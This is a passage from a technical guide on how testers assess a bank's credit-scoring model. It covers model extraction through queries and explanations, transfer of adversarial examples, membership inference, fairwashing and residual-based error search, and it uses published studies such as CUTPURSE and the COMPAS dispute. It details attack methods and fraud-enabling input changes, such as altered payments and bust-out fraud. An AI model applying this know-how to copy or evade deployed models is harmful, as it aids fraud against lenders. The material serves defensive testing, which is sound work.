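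The bank's testers therefore need typical requests, to see how the surrogate treats real customers, and uniform inputs, to look for branches that real customers don't reach. They should also include altered requests, such as refused customers with NT$20,000 added to a payment, because, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, agreement on altered inputs matters to someone preparing adversarial examples. The testers should draw all three sets before they start choosing queries adaptively. If they test on queries chosen for being close to the boundary, they will probably underestimate agreement on ordinary requests.

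A single fidelity score also doesn't show how many queries the copy took. In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries, and comparing how many queries different methods need to reach the same fidelity. The bank could measure fidelity after 30, 60, 120 and 240 requests. If the curve is flat by 120, only a very tight limit on requests would make a difference. If it is still climbing at 240, an attacker with a few more accounts would make a more faithful copy than the test did. Some commercial tools already produce these figures. Dreadnode's documentation, *Traditional ML Red Teaming*, says its tool reports fidelity for each class and plots fidelity against query budget.

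An attacker's test queries come out of the same budget as the training queries. Holding back 48 of 240 queries for testing leaves 192 for training, and a measured fidelity of 90% would still have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The bank can avoid this trade-off by testing the outsiders' surrogates on its own 5,000 requests, and may then know better than an attacker would how closely they match the deployed model.

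### Whether explanations make copying easier

Gradients provide the strongest evidence that explanations help an attacker. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so Milli and colleagues could recover them with one query. They also proved that for a neural network with one hidden layer of h units, under certain conditions, the number of gradient queries needed grows only as h log h, regardless of the number of inputs. In the digit experiment mentioned earlier, where 10 gradient queries were as effective as 1,000 ordinary ones, the target was 95% accuracy rather than 95% fidelity.

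This doesn't apply to the credit model. A tree's prediction is flat between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker learns nothing from it.

Counterfactuals are more of a concern because each one gives the attacker a point just across the decision boundary. Oksuz and colleagues report that Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to copy models of US census incomes with about 93% fidelity in 1,000 queries. Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, although they assumed a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses. The review covers 13 studies of extraction but does not rank them, because they differ in the type of model, the attacker's data, the measure of success and the query budget, which ranges from one query to 20 million.

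The bank's run B returns SHAP values, so the most relevant studies are those on SHAP and LIME. The Autolycus attack starts with a few records and obtains an explanation with each prediction. It then alters the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and queries the model with the altered records. On census incomes, it reportedly copied a decision tree with 93.7% fidelity in 1,000 queries, while an earlier attack took 18,323 to copy one exactly. But these results don't show whether the explanations were responsible for the lower number of queries, since the attack also has its own way of choosing queries.

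Magara and colleagues examined the attack's components across 30 combinations of six datasets and five kinds of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each input separately), k-nearest neighbours (which copies the answers of similar past cases), decision trees and random forests (which average many trees). They limited the attack to 1,000 queries, or 100 for the smallest dataset. They measured fidelity as the surrogate's overall agreement with the deployed model on held-back records.

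First, they ignored the explanation's ranking and picked at random which inputs to alter. On average this made no difference. Compared with random picking, following SHAP's ranking changed fidelity by −0.2 percentage points and following LIME's by −0.6, and both intervals included zero. Individual results varied a lot, however. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 for a logistic regression.

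Unlike SHAP, LIME also divides each numerical input into bins and reports the edges of the bin the record falls in. If the bin for a customer's payment runs from NT$1,000 to NT$5,000, the attacker can try payments just below NT$1,000 or just above NT$5,000. Choosing values this way raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average compared with taking small steps from the current value, and by up to 41 points on data about crop-growing conditions.

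Magara and colleagues found that an attacker can estimate the edges even if a bank hides them. By default, LIME puts the edges at the quartiles of its background data, the values below which 25%, 50% and 75% of records fall. The edges therefore depend on the customers' data rather than on the model, and anyone with similar records can estimate them. On the crop data, a single record for each class was enough to match the benefit of the service's own edges. Across the 12 combinations where edges had clearly helped, the service's edges did no better than the attacker's. The service's edges had an advantage, of about 5 points, only when the attacker's records covered fewer than half of the classes.

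The full CUTPURSE attack combines these attacker-made edges with boundary search and deliberately varied records, and requests no explanations. The table gives fidelity in percent for some of the combinations.

| Data and model | Predictions only, no edges | Autolycus with edges hidden | Autolycus with LIME's edges | Predictions only, own edges | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, logistic regression | 38.9 | 39.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 91.6 |
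| Crops, random forest | 64.3 | 59.5 | 82.2 | 86.1 | 91.3 |
| Census incomes, random forest | 81.0 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 87.5 |
| Nursery-school applications, k-nearest neighbours | 69.0 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Average of all 30 combinations | 68.8 | 69.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.1 |

For logistic regression on the crop data, fidelity rose from 38.9% to 91.6%. The home-made edges account for 43 points of that rise, and the better choice of queries for the other 9. On the four datasets with numerical inputs, CUTPURSE beat Autolycus by 6.9 points on average. Part of that lead came from the step sizes the two attacks used when altering a record. When both used the same step-size rule, the lead was 4.0 or 5.5 points, depending on the rule.

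On the two datasets containing only categories, CUTPURSE did 2.5 points worse than Autolycus. The software stores categories as numbers, so a "quartile" of them depends on the arbitrary order of the codes. CUTPURSE also sometimes fell behind the simpler attacks when it had only 100 queries, of which it could use up to 55 on boundary search and varied records. In the examples reported, it had caught up by 250 queries, close to the bank's budget of 240.

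The credit data are mostly numerical, and only three of the 23 inputs are truly categorical. But the bank shouldn't expect gains like those on the crop data, which have 17 classes and so give a weak copy far more ways to be wrong. The census data are a closer match, with two classes and a mix of input types, and CUTPURSE raised average fidelity on them from about 80% to 84%. The study didn't include gradient-boosted trees, and it assumed that the attacker sees probabilities, knows the kind of model and has some realistic records.

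The results also affect how the bank should calculate Δ, the extra success that explanations give an attacker. On the crop data with logistic regression, explanations appear to increase success by 41.5 points if the attacker without them takes small steps from known records, but to reduce it by 1.9 points if that attacker calculates the bin edges instead. The bank should therefore compare run B with the best attack it can mount without explanations. Run A is unsuitable because it withholds the predicted risks as well as the SHAP values, so the testers need a further run of 240 requests that returns only the risks.

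## Finding weaknesses through a surrogate, and how surrogates mislead

A surrogate is a copy of the deployed model that testers can inspect and query without limit. They can extract rules from it, find where it disagrees with the deployed model, try attacks on it, and use it to check whether the deployed model reveals who was in its training data. Because the results describe the copy, testers still need to confirm them on the deployed model.

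### Reading a simple surrogate

In the O'Reilly article, Hall suggests studying the rules in a surrogate tree, the number of people in each of its segments, and the coefficients of a linear surrogate. Suppose one branch of the bank's surrogate tree predicts approval for all customers whose latest payment was on time, whose credit limit is above NT$150,000 and who last paid more than NT$8,000. An attacker could use this rule to impersonate an approved customer, so the testers ask which conditions an attacker could meet. A customer can't set the credit limit but can make a larger payment. The testers take refused customers who meet the other two conditions, raise their latest payment above NT$8,000, and send the altered records to the deployed model. If it still refuses them, the rule holds only for the surrogate.

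The number of customers in a branch shows how much evidence supports its rule. A branch with 1,400 of the 9,054 test customers is based on many of the model's replies, while one with 12 may be an accident of sampling. Branch sizes also help with monitoring. Hall gives the example of a leaf that held 0.1% of a random forest's training data but receives 75% of live requests in an hour, which could mean somebody has found a favourable combination of inputs and is repeating it.

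Coefficients are easier to judge when the tester multiplies them by a change an attacker could make. Hall and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate to a simple decision tree's predictions for customers in the credit data whose latest payment was at least two months late, and it accounted for 73% of the variation in those predictions. Its coefficient for the latest payment was 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, so paying another NT$20,000 raises the surrogate's predicted risk by about 1 percentage point. Adding the same amount to the payment two months earlier lowers it by about 1.2 points. These small effects don't rule out the NT$20,000 trick against that tree, because a tree's predictions move in jumps and a straight line spreads each jump over the whole range. The slope can be tiny even if some customers' risk falls sharply at a threshold. The tester should try several payment amounts on individual customers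 before dismissing the trick.

Hall and colleagues warn that surrogates are usually rough approximations, and advise checking them against plots made directly from the original model. They demonstrated this on artificial data in which the correct answer was 1 whenever

x₁x₄ + |x₈|x₉² ≥ 0.42

and 0 otherwise, except that they switched about 15% of the answers at random. They trained a gradient-boosted model on the data and a surrogate tree on that model's predictions. For values of x₉ between about −1 and 1, the surrogate's branches combined x₉ with other inputs, which suggested that its effect depended on them. They then plotted the original model's partial dependence (the average prediction as one input varies) and its ICE curves (the same thing for single cases). The ICE curves spread away from the average over the same range of x₉. This fits the formula, because when x₉ is near zero the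 second term almost vanishes and x₁x₄ decides the answer.

The agreement is good evidence because the tree came from a copy and the curves came from the model itself. But Hall and colleagues knew the formula in advance. Both methods also used the same data, so neither would have shown much about regions with no data.

### Mapping the disagreements

If the bank's surrogate tree agrees with the deployed model on 90% of requests, the other 10% may be more interesting. The testers can label each held-back request "agree" or "disagree" and train another small tree to predict the label. They might find, for example, that disagreement rises to 35% among customers with high limits and one recent late payment.

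Either the surrogate is too crude in that region, or the deployed model does something unusual there, such as reacting sharply to one combination of inputs. The testers can query the model at more points in the region and fit a more flexible surrogate. If the new surrogate agrees with the model, they can examine what it learned that the small tree missed. If it doesn't, they should study the deployed model's outputs directly. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly recommends comparing local and global surrogates, because a global one can smooth away differences between regions.

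A surrogate can closely match a model's outputs and still miss something important. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes linear surrogates that did this with a neural network and predicted the true outcomes less accurately than the network did. They missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part accounted for its higher accuracy. In some cases the surrogates were also less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data.

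A surrogate also copies the deployed model's mistakes, so comparing the two won't reveal errors they share. To find those errors, Hall suggests a benchmark model trained on true outcomes. When its prediction differs greatly from the deployed model's, the bank can send the case to a person and record it as a possible attack.

### Trying attacks on the surrogate first

An adversarial example transfers if it was built to fool one model and also fools another. The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the deployed model. The bank's own testers can run most attacks directly on the containerised copy, so transfer matters mainly in the outsiders' runs, where requests are limited. A team with 240 requests might use 200 to train a surrogate and the other 40 to send the deployed model examples that fool the surrogate. If 10 of those examples also fool the deployed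 model, the transfer rate is 25%.

That figure needs to be compared with the success rate among refused customers chosen without the surrogate. If the same kind of change succeeds for 9 of 40 of them, the surrogate has added almost nothing. The bank can run this comparison on its own copy without counting it against the outsiders' budget.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) measured how well attacks transferred between nine models, using data about credit, phishing web addresses and hospital patients. The altered records had to obey rules about how the inputs relate to each other, but a real applicant might still be unable to produce a record that obeys them. The table shows how attacks built on other models affected XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosted tree program. The figures are recall, the percentage of cases in the attacked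 class that XGBoost still classified correctly, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Model used to build the attack | Credit | Phishing | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.9 | 97.4 | 80.4 |
| XGBoost itself | 10.3 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| RLN (neural network) | 11.8 | 57.0 | 70.7 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 24.2 | 77.9 | 67.4 |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 29.1 | 46.6 | 60.8 |
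| TabICL (pre-trained on artificial tables) | 36.8 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| STG (neural network) | 58.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

The choice of stand-in greatly affected how much damage the attacks did. On the credit data, attacks built on RLN were nearly as damaging as attacks built on XGBoost itself, while those built on STG did little. But RLN was one of the weakest stand-ins on the hospital data, so a tester can't pick the best one from a published ranking. These models also weren't strictly surrogates, because they were trained on true outcomes rather than XGBoost's predictions. The results therefore show how well attacks transfer between models trained for the same task when none is a copy of the target.

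Choosing a surrogate of the same kind as the target doesn't always produce stronger attacks. On the credit data, attacks built on a random forest, which is made of trees like XGBoost, left XGBoost with 42.1% recall, while attacks built on VIME, a neural network, left it with 10.2%. This may be because the attack could follow gradients on the neural network but had to use a slower search on the trees. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), attacks built on logistic regression, a linear model, worked about as well as those built on XGBoost, with average success rates of 50.5% and 50.1% across eight combinations of dataset and target.

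The surrogate with the highest fidelity may not be the best for attacks either. In *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), the security company SpecterOps trained surrogates of three detectors of disguised PowerShell scripts, which attackers use to run commands on Windows computers. A random forest and a boosted-tree model matched one detector most closely, but attacks built on a neural network transferred best. When SpecterOps then attacked the most promising surrogates, many altered scripts evaded the surrogate but not the real detector.

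Optimising an attack too heavily can cause this kind of failure, because the attack comes to depend on quirks of the surrogate. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) compares an attack that changes the input in a single step with one that refines it over many steps. Both were built on a neural network and tested on a random forest that detects malware. The single-step attack's ratio of success on the forest to success on the neural network was 19.4% higher on average. With changes limited to 0.010, it fooled the forest 18.9% of the time, compared with 16.0% for the refined attack.

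The way a target processes its inputs can also cancel an attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes this for images, where a target may smooth away the pixel changes that the attack made. In the bank's system, an extra payment of NT$80 would have no effect if the software rounded payments to the nearest NT$1,000 before scoring them.

The surrogate's own resistance to attack seems to matter less. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports no clear relationship between an image model's resistance and how well attacks built on it transfer. But the comparison used only ten models, and the correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

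An attacker may not need the target's exact data. Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker a model of the same kind as the target but only a tenth of the records the target used. This made little difference on the hospital data, but having the exact records helped on the phishing data. Because the effect varies by dataset, outsiders attacking the bank's model should build attacks on several surrogates and count only those that succeed on the deployed model.

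### The Proofpoint case

The email filter mentioned earlier shows what a copied model can and cannot prove. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released code for copying Proofpoint's scoring system. They collected scores from email headers (the technical information attached to each message), trained a model to reproduce those scores, and used the copy to learn what kinds of email score well.

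The official vulnerability record, CVE-2019-20634, appeared in March 2020 in the catalogue run by MITRE, a non-profit organisation. It rates the problem's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The problem is classed as a leak of information, with a small effect on confidentiality and none on integrity. However, the record also describes the attacker's aim, which would be to deliver malicious emails.

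Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argues that the researchers had copied only one part of a larger system. The engine they copied detects spam, not viruses, and its score was an intermediate value that the product didn't use directly to block messages. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint still listed every version of its Email Protection product as affected and recommended settings that would stop outsiders from receiving the scores.

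The researchers and the company could both be right. The leak was real and was enough to copy one component, but showing that an attacker could get unwanted email delivered would require sending messages through the complete, up-to-date system and counting how many arrived. Neither the vulnerability record nor the company's response gives such a count. The company's assurance about its other engine also needs testing, and it doesn't cover customers who ran only the older one.

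The bank should therefore report both how many refused customers the payment trick gets past the credit model and how many it gets past the whole process. If the trick gets 9 of 500 past the model but a fraud check stops 7 of them, the model has a weakness that meets the plan's failure criterion, and the whole process currently lets 2 through. The bank would need the first number again if it changed the fraud check.

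### Inferring who was in the training data

Hall's two-layer method for membership inference needs records similar to the bank's customers. Suppose the tester has 2,000 of them:

1. Send 1,000 records to the deployed model and train a surrogate on its replies. Keep the other 1,000 out of training.
2. Run all 2,000 through the surrogate and save its predictions.
3. Train a second model to tell from those predictions which records the surrogate trained on. It may learn, for instance, that the surrogate is more confident about records it has already seen.
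4. Apply this second model to the deployed model's prediction for the person of interest.

The method works only if the deployed model behaves on its training records much as the surrogate does on its own. It may not, because the surrogate learned from the deployed model's outputs rather than true outcomes and may have memorised more or less of its training data than the deployed model did.

The bank can check the guesses because it knows who was in the training data. Suppose the second model labels 60% of training customers and 50% of other customers as members. If half the people an attacker asks about are members, a "member" label is right 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50) = 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If only one in 100 is a member, the label is right about 1.2% of the time. The bank should also try the simpler method of guessing "member" whenever the original model's error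 is small. If that works as well, the second model adds nothing. Recent customers make the best comparison group, since Hall used the 9,054 test customers to decide when to stop training.

### Crediting the wrong input: the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Its formula is secret. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation ProPublica approximated it in 2016 with a logistic regression, fitted to scores and public records for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression predicted whether COMPAS had rated a person medium or high risk rather than low. Its inputs were race, sex, age, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

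The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477. For a man aged 25 to 45 charged with a felony, with no earlier or later offences, this raises the predicted probability of a higher rating from 17.9% to 25.9%. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score after accounting for the other inputs.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued that the regression had attributed to race an effect that could be due to age. They plotted COMPAS's raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, usually that of someone with no criminal record. If COMPAS adds up its inputs and a criminal record can only raise the score, these lowest scores show the effect of age alone. They fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from then to age 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

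ProPublica's regression grouped defendants into three age bands. Rudin and colleagues objected, incorrectly, that it assumed a linear effect of age, but the bands cause a similar problem. The median age was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and the critics estimated that this difference alone makes the 27-year-old's score about 0.34 points higher. Both ages fall in the middle band, so the regression does not adjust for the difference between them, and part of the effect of age can appear as an effect of race.

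Rudin and colleagues next subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Leaving race out raised the typical error of their most accurate method only from 0.506 to 0.520. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

This undermines ProPublica's inference from the regression, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race or inputs closely related to it. All four methods had slightly higher error when the researchers left out race, and the researchers had no data on the questions about work, education and drug use. Their surrogate had a misspecified input too, because they counted charges, while the company that owns COMPAS said COMPAS counts arrests. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk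 Scoring*, repeated the analysis with arrests and found that the link to criminal history, which had looked weak, was somewhat clearer.

ProPublica's other main finding didn't rely on the surrogate. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues argue that age could explain much of this gap too, but that dispute is about what counts as fair, not about how to reproduce the score with a surrogate.

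Many surrogates can fit about equally well while relying on different inputs. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes studying the whole set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. A tester can do a simple version of this by refitting the surrogate without the suspect input. If fidelity hardly changes, the surrogate can't show whether the deployed model uses that input. The bank's testers can then find out by changing only that input and querying the deployed model again, which ProPublica couldn't do.

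### Surrogates that hide what a model does

A surrogate can match a model on every real case without using the input that the model depends on. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) demonstrates this with two inputs that always have the same value in real data. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ is at least zero. An attacker guided by the surrogate would change x₁, which has no effect on the model, even though changing x₂ could flip its output. A single query in which the inputs have opposite signs reveals the difference, so testers need some queries that break the usual correlations.

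Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such surrogates mislead people. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and wrote three sets of rules that imitated it with fidelity between 97.3% and 98.9%. They showed 41 law students either the model or one of the imitations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the real model said yes, compared with 70% of those who saw an imitation without race and gender, and 88% of those who saw one that also included inputs the students considered relevant. Only about ten people saw each version, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference is very large.

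Someone can also choose a misleading surrogate on purpose. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues define the term as presenting a high-fidelity surrogate that looks much fairer than the model it describes. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Their follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), finds the best available trade-offs between fidelity and apparent fairness.

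A surrogate with slightly imperfect fidelity can make a model look much fairer than it is. Suppose a model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, in groups of equal size. A surrogate that copies the model's decisions but changes refusals to approvals for 10% of all women reduces the apparent gap from 20 percentage points to 10, and its overall fidelity is still 95%.

 

Comparing fidelity between groups would expose this surrogate, which agrees with the model on 100% of men and 90% of women. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this check and notes that some difference between groups is normal for any imperfect surrogate. A more careful manipulator could evade the check. If the surrogate instead refuses an extra 5% of men and approves an extra 5% of women, the gap still falls to 10 points, but fidelity is 95% in both groups. The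 bank's testers should therefore train their own surrogates instead of relying on one supplied by the model's developers.

Another weakness of local surrogates is that LIME and some versions of SHAP query the model with artificial records that often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploited this by pairing a biased model with a detector for such records, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains. The system used the biased model for real records and a harmless model for artificial ones, so the explanation described the harmless model. Testers can defend against this by using realistic queries and by checking the explanation against how the model's output changes when they alter one input in a real record.

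*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack and tests AXE, a measure of explanation quality. AXE scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones every time. This is encouraging, but the test used a known attack, and a manipulator who knew about AXE might adapt.

### Predicting when a surrogate can be trusted

Recent work tries to identify the individual cases where a surrogate is unreliable. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) shows why average agreement with the model isn't enough to judge a local surrogate. In one experiment, most of the sampled points lay some distance from the case the surrogate was meant to explain. The surrogate matched the model well at those points but much less well near the case itself, so the average overstated how well it matched the model there.

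The paper recommends three checks, which the bank could apply to a refused customer. The testers first compare the surrogate's prediction with the model's for that customer and for close neighbours. They then check that the altered records used to train the surrogate describe possible customers. Finally, they repeat the sampling with different random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. If the latest payment is the most important input in one run and the credit limit in the next, neither result is a good guide to a weakness.

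Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, used data on 5,188 configurations to build an automatic warning for unreliable predictions from a surrogate of a commercial service that rates organisations' cybersecurity. The surrogate was less accurate for organisations with low scores, which also tended to have fewer applicable security checks. The researchers hid some check results, measured how far the surrogate's predictions moved, and labelled the cases where they moved most as unstable. They then trained a second model to recognise unstable cases from the pattern of applicable checks, and used held-back data to set a limit on the risk of accepting a bad prediction.

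The bank could try the same thing by hiding some months of payment history and seeing which customers' predicted risks change most. But a surrogate can be stable and still wrong, so the testers would also need to compare a sample of the accepted predictions with the deployed model's. Statistical guarantees of this kind assume that new cases resemble the held-back ones. An attacker can choose cases that don't, and the only reliable way to check those is to query the deployed model.

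## Finding weaknesses in the model's errors

A surrogate copies the deployed model's mistakes along with its correct answers, so testers need residual analysis to find the mistakes. The bank's testers would follow six steps:

1. Calculate a residual for every customer in data that the model did not train on.
2. Plot the residuals against the predictions, then again for each value of the important inputs.
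3. Read the full records of the customers with the largest residuals.
4. Train a small model to predict the residuals.
5. Search for error slices.
6. Retest each slice on fresh data.

### Three ways to measure an error

Let y be 1 for a customer who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and let p be the predicted probability of default. The three usual residuals are:

Raw: r = y − p

Log-loss: ℓ = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

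Deviance: d = √(2ℓ) if y = 1, and −√(2ℓ) if y = 0

The first two rows below are worked examples. The third is customer 983. Of all the customers in the test data who defaulted, the constrained model gave this one the lowest probability of default.

| Outcome | Predicted risk | Raw | Log-loss | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 59.5% | 0.405 | 0.519 | 1.019 |
| Repaid | 23.6% | −0.236 | 0.269 | −0.734 |
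| Defaulted (customer 983) | 0.8% | 0.992 | 4.826 | 3.107 |

The first two decisions were correct at the bank's 30% cutoff, but their residuals are not zero because residuals measure how far the predicted probability was from the outcome. Log-loss is best for finding confident mistakes. If the predicted risk for a defaulter falls from 5% to 0.8%, the raw residual rises only from 0.95 to 0.99, while the log-loss rises from 3.00 to 4.83. Deviance residuals, which Hall (2017) used in an early notebook on the credit data, carry the same information as log-loss but add a sign, so a plot separates unexpected defaults from unexpected repayments. Raw residuals are most useful for groups. If a group's average raw residual is 0.10, its default rate was 10 percentage points higher than the model predicted.

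The constrained model's average log-loss on the test customers was 0.426. For comparison, assigning every customer the same 21.9% risk, the share who defaulted, would give 0.526.

### Errors by repayment status

Hall and colleagues plotted the unconstrained model's deviance residuals separately for each value of PAY_0, the latest repayment status. The model often failed to predict defaults when PAY_0 was 1 or lower, which left large positive residuals, and often failed to predict repayments when it was 2 or higher, which left large negative residuals. PAY_0 was also the most important input according to SHAP. Hall and colleagues concluded that the model relied too heavily on this one input, and was explainable but probably not trustworthy.

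The constrained model has the same pattern. The figures below come from Hall's residual notebook, which flags customers whose predicted risk is above 25%.

| Latest status (PAY_0) | Customers who defaulted | Defaulters the model missed | Repayers the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (undocumented) | 12.4% | 88.1% | 3.9% |
| −1 (paid on time) | 16.8% | 73.3% | 8.7% |
| 0 (undocumented) | 12.1% | 85.7% | 3.7% |
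| 1 month late | 32.5% | 7.0% | 77.1% |
| 2 months late | 70.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 months late | 74.8% | 0% | 100% |

The table doesn't prove that the model relies too much on PAY_0. Among customers with a status of 0, 12.1% defaulted. If nothing in the 23 inputs distinguished these defaulters from the other customers in the group, the best prediction for everyone in it would be 12.1%, and the model would miss every defaulter. The average raw residual in each row is a better test. If it is close to zero, the predicted risk is right on average and the model lacks the information to do better. If it is clearly positive, the model lowers its predicted risk too much for a good status.

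Some evidence points to missing information. Hall (2020) tried to repair an unconstrained model by adding an input for how much a customer's bills varied and by allowing deeper trees. The AUC rose only from 0.7804 to 0.7825, and Hall concluded that a real improvement would need new data, such as customers' debt-to-income ratios. Two customers were also among the five worst missed defaults for both this model and the constrained one, even though Hall built the models with different software, settings and training customers.

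Either way, someone who plans to borrow and not repay would benefit from looking like the customers in the first three rows, and the latest status is easier to control than six months of history. In one version of this, which lenders call bust-out fraud, the borrower pays reliably until the credit limit goes up, spends all of it and disappears. The residuals come from different people, so they show which profile to imitate but not how much one customer would gain by changing status. To measure that gain, testers have to alter the input, as Hall (2019) did when recalculating the log-loss with PAY_0 set to the same value for everyone.

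The table also shows a flaw in the bank's plan. The plan counts it as a failure if the model approves defaulters in some group at a rate at least 20 percentage points above the rate for all defaulters. With the 30% cutoff, the model approves 45.8% of all defaulters. It approves at least 85.7% of those with a status of 0, because raising the cutoff from 25% to 30% can only add approvals. But a model with perfectly accurate probabilities could have the same gap of about 40 points in any low-risk group. The bank should instead compare each group's default rate with its average predicted risk, and count a difference of, say, 5 points as a failure.

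### Reading the worst cases

A tester can learn details from individual customers' records that a plot alone would not show. Customer 983 had a credit limit of NT$500,000 and a status of −2 in all six months. In a later notebook, Hall labels −2 as "no consumption", but this customer's September bill was NT$45,106. The customer also paid slightly more than the full August bill in September, so −2 may include people who clear their balance. Four of the five customers with the largest residuals had paid at least their full August bill in September, and all five then defaulted.

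SHAP can divide a log-loss among the inputs just as it divides a prediction. For customer 983, the largest contributions to the loss came from the latest payment (0.61), the credit limit (0.40) and the August payment (0.35). All three would normally count in a customer's favour. Hall suggests checking whether anyone with a residual like this could have tampered with the training data or the scoring code, but a sudden illness or job loss would produce the same record.

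By contrast, among customers who repaid, four of the five that the unconstrained model got most wrong had bills of NT$2,400 or less. One owed NT$150, had been up to seven months late, and received a predicted risk of 88.6%. These customers may have forgotten a trivial debt. The constrained model can't treat a small overdue bill as less serious than a large one, all else being equal, because a larger bill can only lower the predicted risk. The constraint can't fully explain these errors, because the unconstrained model made them.

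A simpler linear model that Hall trained as a benchmark points to a similar group. It correctly classified 502 test customers whom the constrained model misclassified. About 98% of them had repaid, and half had a latest bill of less than NT$415. However, the linear model flagged customers only if their predicted risk was above 30%, compared with 25% for the constrained model. One customer on Hall's list had a predicted risk of 26.2% from the linear model and 25.4% from the constrained one, so the linear model classified this customer correctly despite predicting a higher risk. A fair comparison would set the cutoffs so that both models flag the same number of people, and would also count the customers whom only the constrained model classified correctly.

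The lead is still worth investigating. If the model refuses many reliable customers because of tiny debts, it is making harmful predictions on ordinary inputs, without an attacker.

### Training a model to predict the errors

Hall next trained two small decision trees to predict the constrained model's log-loss, one on customers who repaid and one on those who defaulted. Each explained about 89% of the variation, which Hall took as a sign that strong patterns remained in the residuals.

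This doesn't follow. For customers who repaid, the log-loss is −ln(1 − p), which depends only on the model's prediction, p. A tree that predicts this loss has learned which customers the model rates as risky, so it is a surrogate for the model. The same is true of the tree for customers who defaulted. The 89% is evidence that a small tree can imitate the model well, but not evidence about patterns the model missed.

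In the tree for customers who repaid, the residuals were highest for those who were at least two months late in September, had also been late in May and June, and had an August bill below about NT$18,777. Hall suggests sending anyone who matches this rule to a person or another model, because the prediction is likely to be wrong. But the tree was fitted only to customers who repaid. About 71% of all test customers who were two months late defaulted, so a prediction of default may well be correct for most people who match the rule.

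A tree trained on all customers' raw residuals, y − p, avoids the problem. If the model's probabilities are right for every kind of customer, these residuals average zero in every group, so a tree that can predict them for customers it hasn't seen shows that the probabilities are wrong for some groups. A leaf with an average residual of 0.12 contains customers whose risk the model understates by an average of 12 percentage points, and an attacker might want to imitate them.

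In 2019, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou turned this idea into an auditing method called multiaccuracy. They train a simple model, the auditor, to find patterns in the residuals. A model is multiaccurate if, for every function c that the auditor could learn,

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ α

where E means the average over customers and α is the tolerance. If the auditor finds a pattern that exceeds α, the method adjusts the predictions to remove it and then audits them again. It needs only the model's predictions and a set of cases with known outcomes.

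The tolerance matters for security because it can allow large errors in small groups. For a single group, with c equal to 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, the formula multiplies the group's share of customers by its average residual. If the model understates the risk of 5% of customers by 12 percentage points, the result is 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006, which a tolerance of 0.01 would allow. A group containing 0.5% of customers could have its risk understated by 40 percentage points and score only 0.002. An attacker could still use that group, so the bank's testers should also check the average residual in small groups.

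### Searching for error slices

A tree splits the customers into groups that don't overlap, so it can miss a slice that cuts across its branches. Automated slice search checks many overlapping groups instead. Slice Finder, published by Chung, Kraska and colleagues in 2019, starts with single conditions, such as "two months late", and adds conditions to slices whose loss isn't high enough. It keeps a slice if its members' average loss is much higher than everyone else's, relative to how widely losses vary, and the difference passes a significance test.

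SliceLine, published by Sagadeeva and Boehm in 2021, gives each slice a score that balances its error against its size:

score = w(e_S / e − 1) − (1 − w)(n / n_S − 1)

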